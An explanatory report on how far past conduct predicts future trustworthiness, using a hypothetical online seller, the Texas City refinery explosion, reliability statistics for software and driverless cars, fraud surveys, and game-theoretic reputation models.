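# Lagging and Leading Signals of Trustworthiness: Can Past Conduct Guard Against Present Harm?

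## What are lagging and leading signals of trustworthiness?

A reputation is what people believe about an actor because of what that actor has done before. Buyers, lenders, employers and regulators rely on reputations when they cannot inspect an actor directly. They usually want protection from a future harm, such as a fraud, a default or an explosion, but their evidence is about past conduct.

A hypothetical seller on an online marketplace has completed 1,000 sales, averaging $20 each, with no complaints. A buyer is about to pay this seller $20,000 in advance for a single item. The past sales are good evidence that the seller can ship items and that the seller preferred delivering to cheating when about $20 was at stake. They are much weaker evidence of what the seller will do when one theft would bring in as much as all the past sales combined. Nobody has seen how the seller acts in that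 position, and the seller may not know either.

The buyer here is the trustor, the party deciding whether to rely on an actor. The record is the observed history of the seller's conduct, and the reputation is what buyers believe based on that record and tell each other. A reputation can mislead even when the record is accurate, because people compress the record when they pass it on (a star rating can reduce a thousand transactions to one number). The buyer's exposure, the most that one act can cost the buyer, is $20,000. Trustworthiness is a property of the seller, and a trustworthy seller would in fact send the item. Trust is the buyer's attitude, which a fraudster tries to gain without being trustworthy.

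### Trust and reliance

Beyond that, philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out. Two accounts matter here because the trustor would look for different evidence under each.

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), notes that people can go on relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoner has tampered with the food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy food there. They can rely on the new security guards to frighten off the next poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep him careful. For Baier, trust is instead reliance on another person's good will toward oneself, as distinct from habit, fear or any other motive compatible with ill will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have felt disappointed if he had slept in one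 day, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed. From here on, "betrayal" means a deliberate harmful act by an actor whom somebody has trusted.

Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She also describes trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B normally has some discretion in looking after C, and can overstep it even with good will. Her example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple, who means well but has still been untrustworthy as a babysitter. Specifying C also clarifies the seller's case, since a thousand buyers each trusted the seller with $20 but none did with $20,000.

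The political theorist Russell Hardin bases trust on interest rather than on good will, as Baier does. In a passage of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". A trusts B because A thinks that B wants their relationship to continue and so has reasons of B's own to take A's interests into account. On this account, customers can trust a shopkeeper who treats them well to keep their business. By Baier's test that looks more like reliance, at least if profit is the shopkeeper's only motive. Laurence Becker went further and argued that "cognitive" trust of Hardin's sort is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, reports this objection and replies that Becker over-simplifies considerably.

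It is also unclear how well either account applies beyond people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust between persons as the dominant paradigm, while noting work on trust in institutions and in artificial intelligence. The idea of good will is hard to apply to an oil company. Hardin's account fits companies better, since a firm can have an interest in keeping its customers. This report therefore uses "trust" for any case in which a trustor knowingly leaves something within an actor's power to harm and expects the actor not to harm it, whatever the basis for that expectation.

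The dispute still matters in practice. A thousand good deliveries could equally come from a seller who has good will, wants the next thousand customers, fears the marketplace's penalties, or posts parcels every Tuesday out of habit. These four sellers would have the same record, but they may act differently when the $20,000 is at stake. The buyer therefore needs to know what has been producing the good conduct, but can observe only the conduct itself.

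### From business cycles to refineries

The words "leading" and "lagging" come from economics. In the late summer of 1937, as the US economy entered a steep recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, which statistical series would best indicate when the recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks, and the Bureau published their list in May 1938. Recovery began in June. *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1983) reports that its first signs appeared in the leading indicators they had identified. *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* (Klein and Moore, 1982) records that monthly publication of the figures began in 1961.

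An economic series leads if it tends to turn before the economy as a whole does, and lags if it tends to turn afterwards. In a revised list he drew up in 1950, Moore included new orders for durable goods, building contracts and the average working week in manufacturing among the leaders, and bank lending rates and manufacturers' inventories among the laggers. The leaders turn early because factories book orders before they fill them, and managers can cut hours sooner than they can cut staff.

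Moore later tested his 1950 list against the business cycles of 1948 to 1975. Although he was evaluating his own work, the test was fair because he could not have used those cycles to draw up the list. Across all the series, 75 percent of the timing comparisons fell in the expected class, against 77 percent in the data from before 1938. The lead time was much less consistent. At the six peaks of the period, the leading group turned down before the economy by an average that ranged from 6 to 21 months. Someone watching these series could therefore have predicted the order of events correctly and still misjudged the date of a downturn by more than a year.

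Safety engineers use the same two words in a different sense. In a chemical plant or a refinery, a lagging indicator counts failures that have already occurred, such as injuries, leaks and fires. A leading indicator measures the condition of the safeguards meant to prevent them, such as how many pressure vessels are overdue for inspection or how many alarms work when tested. After accidents at BP sites in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 and Texas City in 2005, regulators and industry bodies began to write the distinction into guidance. *Measuring safety*, an overview by the consultancy Risktec, lists documents from the UK Health and Safety Executive in 2006, the US Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in 2007 and the OECD in 2008. According to CCPS, the 2007 definitions then contributed to an American industry standard of April 2010.

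### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that operators pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for over three hours while none flowed out, and the alarms and instruments that should have warned them gave false indications. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top. The pressure opened three relief valves for six minutes, and fuel shot out of a 1950s vent stack with no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, most likely from the backfire of an idling pickup truck. Fifteen people died and another 180 were injured.

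The refinery's personal injury rate, the number BP watched most closely, had been very low. After the explosion the Board, a federal agency, urged BP to commission an outside review, and BP set up a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) and had mistaken improvement in those rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

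Personal injuries and process accidents have different causes. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents mostly hurt one worker at a time, while process accidents such as explosions come from corrosion, metal fatigue, excess pressure and failed alarms. Getting everyone to hold the handrail will lower the injury rate but won't fix a corroded pipe. Time without a process accident, the panel wrote, "is not necessarily an indication that all is well", and it may breed complacency.

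One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP adopt an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009) agreed that the injury rate is a lagging indicator, but argued that its fault was that it measured personal safety. He was rejecting the view, which one passage of the panel's report suggests, that BP's trouble was watching lagging indicators when it should have watched leading ones.

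Hopkins seems to be right, and the Board's own findings support him. The refinery had seen 23 deaths in the 30 years before the disaster, and many releases of hazardous material. Those are lagging signals, just as the injury rate is, but the releases were evidence of the relevant danger. The share of staff who have completed a course on avoiding falls is a leading indicator, and it would have been useless here. Whether evidence comes early enough and whether it concerns the right danger are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

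There were leading signals as well. The Board's report covers a 2002 study that warned of a major incident at the site, a 2003 audit that found "The condition of infrastructure and assets is poor", and a key risk for 2005 that read "Texas City kills someone". Meanwhile, BP had set targets for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005. Investigators who work backwards from an explosion will find warnings, however, and one case cannot show how many refineries with equally bad audits never exploded, so how well such signs predict harm remains an empirical question. BP had information about the danger, but some of it did not reach senior management. The panel found that BP pooled its data at each level of reporting, so the head of the refining and marketing business did not see figures for individual refineries, much as a star rating hides the individual scores behind it.

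The refinery is in one respect an easier case than the seller, because a seller can deal honestly until the large payment arrives and then cheat. Nobody at Texas City meant to kill anyone, and a tower's failure does not depend on whether inspectors are present.

### Evidence about the future comes from the past

All evidence comes from the past, including leading signals. The 2003 audit described pipes as they were in 2003, and new orders in March are orders that customers have already placed. A leading signal differs from a lagging one in what it is evidence of.

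A lagging signal is evidence produced by the outcomes of past acts. To predict the next act from the seller's past deliveries, the trustor has to infer why the seller delivered, then assume that the same cause is still present and will be strong enough this time. A leading signal is evidence about an actor's present state, plans or incentives, available before the act it bears on. It lets the trustor look more directly at what will produce the act. For example, the buyer can check whether the seller has the item, is behind on debts or is offering the account itself for sale, and whether the marketplace will hold the $20,000 until the item arrives. The last check concerns only incentives, and the buyer can make it without knowing anything about the seller's character.

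Leading signals are more direct, but they are not automatically safer. A seller can fake a photograph of the item much more easily than 1,000 sales. Leading signals also go stale, and by March 2005 the 2003 audit was already old. The same fact can be both a lagging and a leading signal. Three late deliveries last month are outcomes of past acts, but they may also be the first sign that the seller is running out of money.

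### Three parts of the temporal gap

The temporal gap is the time between the latest conduct that the evidence reflects and the act for which the trustor gives trust. It involves three separate problems.

Misconduct may already have happened without anyone reporting it. Suppose the seller ships 40 orders a week and buyers wait three weeks before they complain. Then the latest 120 sales could all have gone wrong without a complaint so far, and the clean record of 1,000 sales is evidence about only the first 880. Faster and fuller reporting helps with this problem, which also occurs inside firms. The panel thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses.

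However, reporting doesn't help when an actor has changed since its record was made. The seller may have fallen into debt or sold the account to a stranger, but the account still shows the 1,000 sales. Companies, too, often keep the same name while their managers and budgets change. The Texas City refinery belonged to Amoco until the merger with BP in 1999, and the panel found high turnover among BP's refinery managers. The trustor therefore needs to examine the actor as it is now.

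The third problem is that the record may not cover the new situation. The seller may be exactly the person who made those 1,000 sales, all honestly reported, and still never have held $20,000 of somebody else's money. This isn't strictly a matter of time, since a record that ended a minute ago would have the same gap. It belongs with the other two problems because it also undermines the inference from what the actor did to what the actor will do. The remedy, where there is one, is to observe the actor under conditions like the new ones, or to make the new conditions more like the old. The problems can also overlap, as when seeing a large payment changes the seller.

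Suppose the buyer has dealt with all three: the record covers every past act, someone has just examined the seller and found no change, and the record includes plenty of $20,000 sales. The next act could still come as a surprise, because the seller may not have decided yet, in which case there is no decision to discover. If the seller decides by tossing a fair coin, a buyer who knows everything about the seller can do no better than a probability of one half. If people choose freely, meaning that the same person in the same circumstances could have done otherwise, their choices may be equally unpredictable. Philosophers have not settled whether people do choose that way, and the buyer does not have to settle it before paying.

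## How much does a clean record say about the next act?

A buyer can't know what a seller will decide, but can use a record of 1,000 sales without a complaint to estimate the chance that the next sale will go well. One common method treats the sales like flips of a coin with unknown bias. Each sale has the same probability p of going well, and the buyer initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely.

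Suppose r sales go well and s go badly. A given p would produce that record with a probability proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. Because the buyer began with no preference among the values of p, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating beliefs on evidence) makes that same expression the shape of the buyer's belief afterwards. Mathematicians call this curve a Beta distribution. The probability that the next sale goes well is the average of p under the curve, which is the integral of p^(r+1) × (1 − p)^s divided by the integral of p^r × (1 − p)^s. The integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b from 0 to 1 equals a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, so nearly everything cancels and leaves

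(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposes scoring online traders as if each had started with one good sale and one bad one. A newcomer scores 1/2, and a seller with seven good sales and one bad one scores 0.8. A seller with 1,000 clean sales scores 1,001/1,002, which implies about a 0.1 percent chance that the next sale fails.

A second calculation needs no starting belief. If the seller's true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean sales in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives f of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean sales it gives 0.3 percent, and a seller with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the seller's rate is below 0.3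 percent, although the Beta curve gives almost the same bound for that probability.

These two rates imply expected losses of 2 cents and 6 cents on another $20 sale, and about $20 and $60 on the $20,000 sale. The formulas use only the number of sales, so they give the same probability of theft at both prices. By these estimates, a discount of a few hundred dollars would make the $20,000 purchase an excellent bargain. But if the true chance of theft at that price were 10 percent, the expected loss would be $2,000, and no sale in the record could rule out that chance.

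Jøsang and Ismail suggest fixing this by giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. Someone then has to choose how many dollars of honest trade count as one good outcome. If the unit is $20, the seller has 1,000 good outcomes and still scores 0.999. If it is $20,000, the whole record counts as one good outcome, the score drops to 2/3, and the expected loss rises to about $6,700. The record gives no reason to prefer either unit.

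### The same process

Both calculations assume that the next act comes from the same process as the earlier ones. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti formalized this assumption in the 1930s as exchangeability. A series of acts is exchangeable for an observer who thinks the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, so that three good sales and one bad one are equally probable wherever the bad one falls. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of good and bad outcomes to be exchangeable must reason as if each had the same fixed but unknown chance of being good, which is the starting point of the Beta calculation.

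A buyer can check whether a seller's clean record applies to the next sale by asking whether that sale could be placed anywhere among the earlier 1,000 without standing out. Another $20 sale probably could, but a $20,000 sale would stand out anywhere. The buyer has to judge this from knowledge of the situation, because 1,000 clean outcomes look the same in any order and can't show that the next sale is of a different kind.

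Predicting someone's conduct from their record also assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we can't justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Logic allows the course of nature to change, and anyone who replies that the future has always resembled the past so far already assumes that past patterns will continue. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. But the problem doesn't help the buyer choose between kinds of evidence, because it applies to an inspection of the seller's bank balance as much as to the sales record.

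In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If he has fed it 100 times, his Beta score is 101/102 on the morning he kills it, higher than ever before. The chicken was not wrong to rely on the past, but it needed to know why the man was feeding it. Men who keep chickens to eat and men who keep them as pets both feed them daily, so no number of feedings would have shown which kind he was.

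### Software that has never failed

A similar difficulty arises with machines that have no motives. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a period without failures shows about a critical computer program. Their most familiar example was the requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They pointed out that even this requirement leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

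Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the observer began with no useful opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini derive a probability of T/(T + t) that it will run for another t hours without failing. This is one half when t equals T, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of completing another 1,000. To get even odds on a billion hours, testers must first observe a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the program. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

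An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons rather than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is even odds that the program runs for a million hours without failing, and the testers have time for only a thousand. They can conclude that the program meets the goal only if they more or less believed it did before the test. The developer's own history doesn't help much either. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as the Beta score, so five successes give 6/7. Even this estimate assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

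Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once every 5,000 years of running.

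Littlewood and Strigini thought testing gave accurate predictions in many cases where the reliability goal was modest and the tests resembled actual use. But they warned that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could yet test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one. The buyer of the $20,000 item would be trying to do something similar.

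In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers looked back and judged that their basic message still held. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but with more simulated hours, the main doubt moves from whether the test is long enough to whether the simulation and the program that checks its results are correct.

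### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same mathematics to test-driving driverless cars. American roads had seen 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. If driverless cars killed people at about the human rate, measuring their rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

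A safe fleet is also likely to fail the death-free test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance.

The hundred-car fleet is now out of date. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis over far greater distances than Google's test cars had covered. But even 100 million miles without a death would not show that a company's fleet is safer than human drivers. The rule of three would put its death rate below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human figure, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating how well machine-learning components perform in particular driving situations, still calls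 mileage alone an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes.

Injuries are common enough to allow a useful comparison. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a company that had 20 over that distance would have good evidence of an improvement. However, its cars would have to drive on similar roads, and human drivers do not report everything. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that injuries are underreported by 25 percent and crashes by 60 percent.

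### Planning for the worst case

The Beta score requires the trustor to judge how likely each possible failure rate is, and few people could defend those judgments. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits only to beliefs that other evidence supports, such as a 50 percent chance that a program has no dangerous fault. Many complete sets of beliefs about the failure rate would fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

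To see how this works, take the assumed figure of 50 percent and suppose that a faulty program fails with probability q at each act. After n acts without failure, the chance of m more is

[0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^n]

If q is high, the program would almost certainly have failed already. If q is tiny, the program will probably get through the next m acts as well. The worst value lies in between. For a program that has completed 1,000 acts without failure and has 1,000 to go, it is about 0.09 percent, at which the program could well have survived so far but still fail in the next 1,000 acts. The formula then gives an 83 percent chance of getting through those acts, compared with the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for an observer with no prior opinion. All of that improvement comes from the initial belief that the program might be perfect.

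A clean record supports more confidence over a shorter future. The same 1,000 acts support about 97 percent confidence in the next 100, and 10,000 clean acts would support the same confidence in the next 1,000. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have used this pattern to build a method for driverless vehicles. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they call it "confidence bootstrapping". The operator deploys vehicles in stages and claims safety only over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". Only a few vehicles are on the road while doubt is greatest, and the predictions improve as safe driving accumulates.

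This seems a sensible way to introduce a new machine, but the initial belief has to come from outside the driving record. For software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that evidence of good design and checking bears on the "probability of perfection". It is harder to say what would justify a 50 percent belief that an online seller would never steal at any price.

The method also works only if later acts resemble earlier ones. A new city, a first winter or a software update can change how the system behaves. Later work applies evidence from before an update by assuming that the update was an improvement, but a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Staged trust also offers little protection against a seller who behaves well in the small stages in order to reach the large one.

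### First offences

Employers often check for a criminal record before they let somebody handle money. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about people who defrauded their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases, 88 percent of the perpetrators had no known fraud charge or conviction before the offence. Another 6 percent had been charged but not convicted, and 4 percent had a prior fraud conviction, compared with 6 percent in *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022). In the 2026 edition, 85 percent of the perpetrators had no known history of workplace discipline for fraud.

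Some of these people may have been first offenders. Others had probably offended before without leaving a trace. The typical fraud in the 2026 survey ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and until then the fraudster's record would have looked the same as an honest colleague's. Detection often leaves no public record either. Employers referred only 54 percent of the cases to law enforcement, down from 69 percent in the 2008 edition. Of those referrals, 72 percent ended in a conviction, which suggests that only about four in ten of the discovered frauds led to a conviction that a later employer could find. Mason Wilder, the ACFE's research director, told Security Management that the unreported fraudsters can go on to new jobs with no paper trail (*New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention*, 2026).

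Most honest people also have clean records, so the 88 percent figure does not show that people with clean records are dangerous. The likelihood ratio compares future fraudsters with honest staff by dividing the probability of a clean record in the first group by the probability in the second. A clean record is strong evidence of honesty if the ratio is near 0 and no evidence either way if it is 1.

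The ACFE studies only fraudsters, so comparing them with honest applicants requires an assumption. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants would commit fraud if hired, and that 99 percent of the other 9,900 have no fraud charge or conviction. If the ACFE's figure applies to the 100, then 88 of them have clean records, as do 9,801 of the honest applicants. The likelihood ratio is 0.88/0.99, or about 0.89. Of the 9,889 applicants with clean records, 88 would commit fraud, so the check reduces the employer's risk from 1 percent to 0.89 percent. Even if every honest applicant had a clean record, the ratio would only fall to 0.88.

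A bad record is considerably more informative. On the same assumptions, 12 future fraudsters and 99 honest applicants have something on file (counting the 2 percent of "other" answers in the survey), so the risk of fraud among them is about 11 percent. That figure depends heavily on the assumed share of honest applicants with something on file. If that share were 5 percent, the risk would fall to 2.4 percent.

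The survey also makes background checks look less effective than they are. Each respondent described the largest fraud he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the survey leaves out applicants whom employers turned away because of a conviction. The ACFE has good reason to say that criminal checks alone would not have stopped most of the frauds it analysed, but its data cannot show how many other frauds such checks prevented.

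Online ratings can have the same weakness as criminal records. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites a finding by Paul Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggested that users returned favours and retaliated. If nearly every seller has a good rating, including most of those who will later cheat, a good rating does little to show which sellers will be honest.

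A record of 1,000 clean $20 sales is much better evidence than a blank criminal record, at least against some kinds of seller. A seller who cheated at random in 1 percent of sales would have about a 1-in-23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 without cheating, so the buyer can practically rule that seller out. But an honest seller and one who cheats only when more than $10,000 is at stake would both be certain to produce this record. The likelihood ratio between those two is therefore exactly 1, and another thousand $20 sales wouldn't change it. *The Beta Reputation System* mentions a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating one another and partly from honest sales.

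### Where past conduct predicts well

A record is still a good guide to the next act when the behaviour is frequent, conditions stay stable and somebody observes the outcomes, as in much of ordinary life.

The length of the clean record needed depends most on how often the harm occurs. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet could show that it crashes no more often after about 1.6 million crash-free miles. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock report that another team compared the 1.3 million miles in Google's early record with human driving and found that the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage. Those miles were too few for any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

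Stable conditions matter just as much, and there is some direct evidence of this for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experience in realistic industrial conditions where engineers chose test cases to represent actual use, predicted reliability from the results, and later found that the predictions held in operation. They also describe comparing several prediction models against a program's own failure history to learn which to trust. This is safer than choosing a formula in advance because it uses the record to test the prediction method as well as the program.

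An online marketplace can meet all three conditions for small purchases. Suppose one seller has failed to deliver 2 of 1,000 parcels and another has failed to deliver 60. Their Beta scores imply failure rates of 0.3 percent and 6.1 percent for the next parcel. Buyers notice when a parcel doesn't arrive, and the next $20 order will probably go through the same packing table and courier as the last thousand, so the difference between the scores is good evidence for choosing a seller.

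Even for the $20,000 sale, the record makes it very unlikely that the seller is careless with orders or cheats at random, so the buyer can focus on whether this payment is large enough to make the seller want to cheat.

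## When does a good reputation make betrayal worthwhile?

A reputation deters cheating because a seller who cheats risks losing future business. Suppose the marketplace seller ships 40 orders a week at $20 each, or about $3,500 a month, and keeps 5 percent as profit, or about $173. Economists use a discount factor to express how much less the seller values later money than money today. With a factor of 0.95 a month, a dollar due in a month is worth 95 cents now. Added up over all the months to come, a steady profit is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, times the monthly amount, which is about $3,500 for this seller. This is the seller's continuation value, the amount an actor expects to gain in future by keeping its reputation.

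Suppose also that one theft would end this business and bring no other penalty. A seller who cares only about money then behaves as long as the continuation value exceeds the gain from betrayal. Stealing $20 would be foolish. But delivering the $20,000 item would earn perhaps $1,000 and preserve the $3,500, a total of less than a quarter of the payment the seller could steal.

A good reputation also creates the opportunity for betrayal. Few buyers would send $20,000 in advance to a seller with no record, so a newcomer rarely gets the chance to steal it. A better reputation increases both what the seller could steal and what they would lose by stealing it, so whether it makes betrayal worthwhile depends on which grows faster.

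### The last sale

Future business can't deter a seller from cheating if there is none left. Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 how much a known ending can weaken the effect of reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from his example, in which a chain store faces potential rivals one after another. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain keeps a monopoly profit of more than 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives the rival b (a number between 0 and 1) and the chain 0, or start a price war, in which the chain loses 1 and the rival gets b − 1, also a loss.

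Every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. When the last rival enters, nobody is left to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the rival knows it. A price war with the second-to-last rival would not change what happens with the last one, so the chain has no reason to fight then either, and that rival knows this too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

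By the same argument, trust between a seller and a series of buyers fails if everyone knows which sale is the last. The seller will keep the last payment without delivering, so the last buyer won't pay. The seller then has no reason to protect its reputation in the sale before, so that buyer won't pay either, and so on back to the first sale.

Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the chain's motives is enough to restore the deterrent. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain can now gain by fighting, because the rivals will take a refusal to fight as proof that it is ordinary. With n rivals still to come, the next one stays out if its belief that the chain enjoys fighting is greater than b^n. If b is one half, 10 percent is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so the first 97 of 100 rivals stay out. If the doubt were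 only one in a thousand, the first 91 would still stay out. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article, explores many of the same issues using models with more institutional detail.

The same arithmetic applies to buyers and sellers. Assume that one seller in ten would never steal, that the rest are opportunists who care only about money, and that a buyer pays if the chance of delivery is at least 1/2. Only an honest seller delivers in the last sale, so the last buyer must believe the seller is honest with a probability of at least 1/2. In the sale before that, opportunists must deliver just often enough for a delivery to raise the next buyer's belief to 1/2. If the current buyer's belief is p, the overall chance of delivery is 2p by Bayes' theorem, so this buyer pays only if p is at least 1/4. The minimum is 1/8 one sale earlier and 1/16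 the sale before that.

Since 10 percent is more than 1/16, every seller delivers every time until four sales remain. In a series of 1,000 equal sales, the first 996 all go well, even though nine sellers in ten are opportunists. On the next sale, the chance of theft jumps from zero to 20 percent, while the Beta formula would have put it at about 0.1 percent. Buyers who understood the situation would still think the seller had a 10 percent chance of being honest, as they did at the start.

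Most sellers don't have a last sale that everybody can predict. An unpredictable ending works like a lower discount factor, because the seller might no longer be trading in any given future month, but it leaves some of the deterrent in place. The dangerous case is a seller who has privately decided to retire or sell the account, because the deterrent is gone but buyers have no reason to trust the seller any less.

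### Waiting for a bigger prize

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can show reliability. People become credible by consistently providing useful services or accurate information, which helps explain how long-term partnerships can survive without binding contracts. But an enemy can also build a reputation as a friend by providing good service, and Sobel's theory describes when the enemy gains more by exploiting that reputation than by preserving it.

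In a hypothetical case, a merchant plans to entrust an agent with $100, then $1,000, then $10,000. A friend would return the money every time. An enemy would return the $100 to get the $1,000, and return the $1,000 to get the $10,000. He would then steal the $10,000. If the merchant had planned to entrust him with $100,000 after that, he would have returned the $10,000 as well.

So the enemy strikes when no later theft is worth waiting for, rather than when the sum reaches a particular size. If the sums grow by 10 percent a month and his monthly discount factor is 0.95, waiting a month multiplies the value of the theft by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so he waits. If they grow by only 5 percent, the multiplier is just under 1 and he steals at once (ignoring any wages he would earn in the meantime).

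The merchant has learned nothing from starting small, just as 1,000 honest $20 sales could not expose a seller who steals only large sums. Refusing to hand over the $10,000 doesn't help if the enemy expects the refusal, because the enemy will then steal the $1,000, the last sum available. Commercial fraudsters use the same method with trade credit. A company pays promptly for small orders from several suppliers, then places large orders with all of them and disappears without paying. In Britain this is called long-firm fraud.

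Good conduct is more informative when an enemy would have been tempted to stop. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, modelled an agent who can stay in business or quit for good as conditions change. A "strong" agent always stays. A "weak" one stays when business is good, quits when it is bad enough, and does either with some probability in between. (By "stakes" they mean how much staying is worth in a given period, which is different from the sum available to steal.) If the public thinks the agent is strong with probability p, and that a weak agent would quit with probability R, then an agent who stays has a new reputation of

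p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − R)]

In good times R is zero, so an agent's reputation doesn't change however long it stays. If p is 50 percent and half of all weak agents would quit in a slump, the reputation of an agent who stays through it rises to 67 percent. A second slump of the same depth adds nothing, because every weak agent willing to quit at that level would already have quit. In the model, reputation therefore depends on the worst conditions an agent has survived rather than how many periods it has lasted.

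This suggests that the buyer of the $20,000 item should look at how the seller behaved when cheating was most tempting so far. The buyer would probably learn more from one $5,000 sale that went well during a bad month for the seller than from several hundred more $20 sales. Even that sale wouldn't prove the seller trustworthy, since a patient enough thief would also have passed up the chance to steal $5,000.

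### Why reputations fade and recover

So far, we have assumed that buyers can see exactly what a seller does. In practice, parcels go missing in the post, and a buyer can't tell a lost parcel from one the seller never sent. Suppose 2 percent of an honest seller's parcels fail to arrive, and 3 percent of a dishonest seller's, because the dishonest seller takes payment for one order in every hundred and sends nothing. Buyers who are 99 percent sure that a seller is honest will still be about 98.5 percent sure after one more complaint. A seller with a very good reputation can therefore cheat now and then with almost no damage to that reputation, and so has a strong incentive to do it.

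After 10,000 sales, though, buyers would expect about 200 missing parcels from the honest seller and 300 from the dishonest one, a difference much too large to be luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when monitoring is imperfect in this way, an opportunist can keep a false reputation only for a limited time, because buyers eventually learn what type of actor they are dealing with. This is somewhat reassuring for a marketplace, but less so for a buyer who must make the $20,000 payment now, because the theorem concerns the long run.

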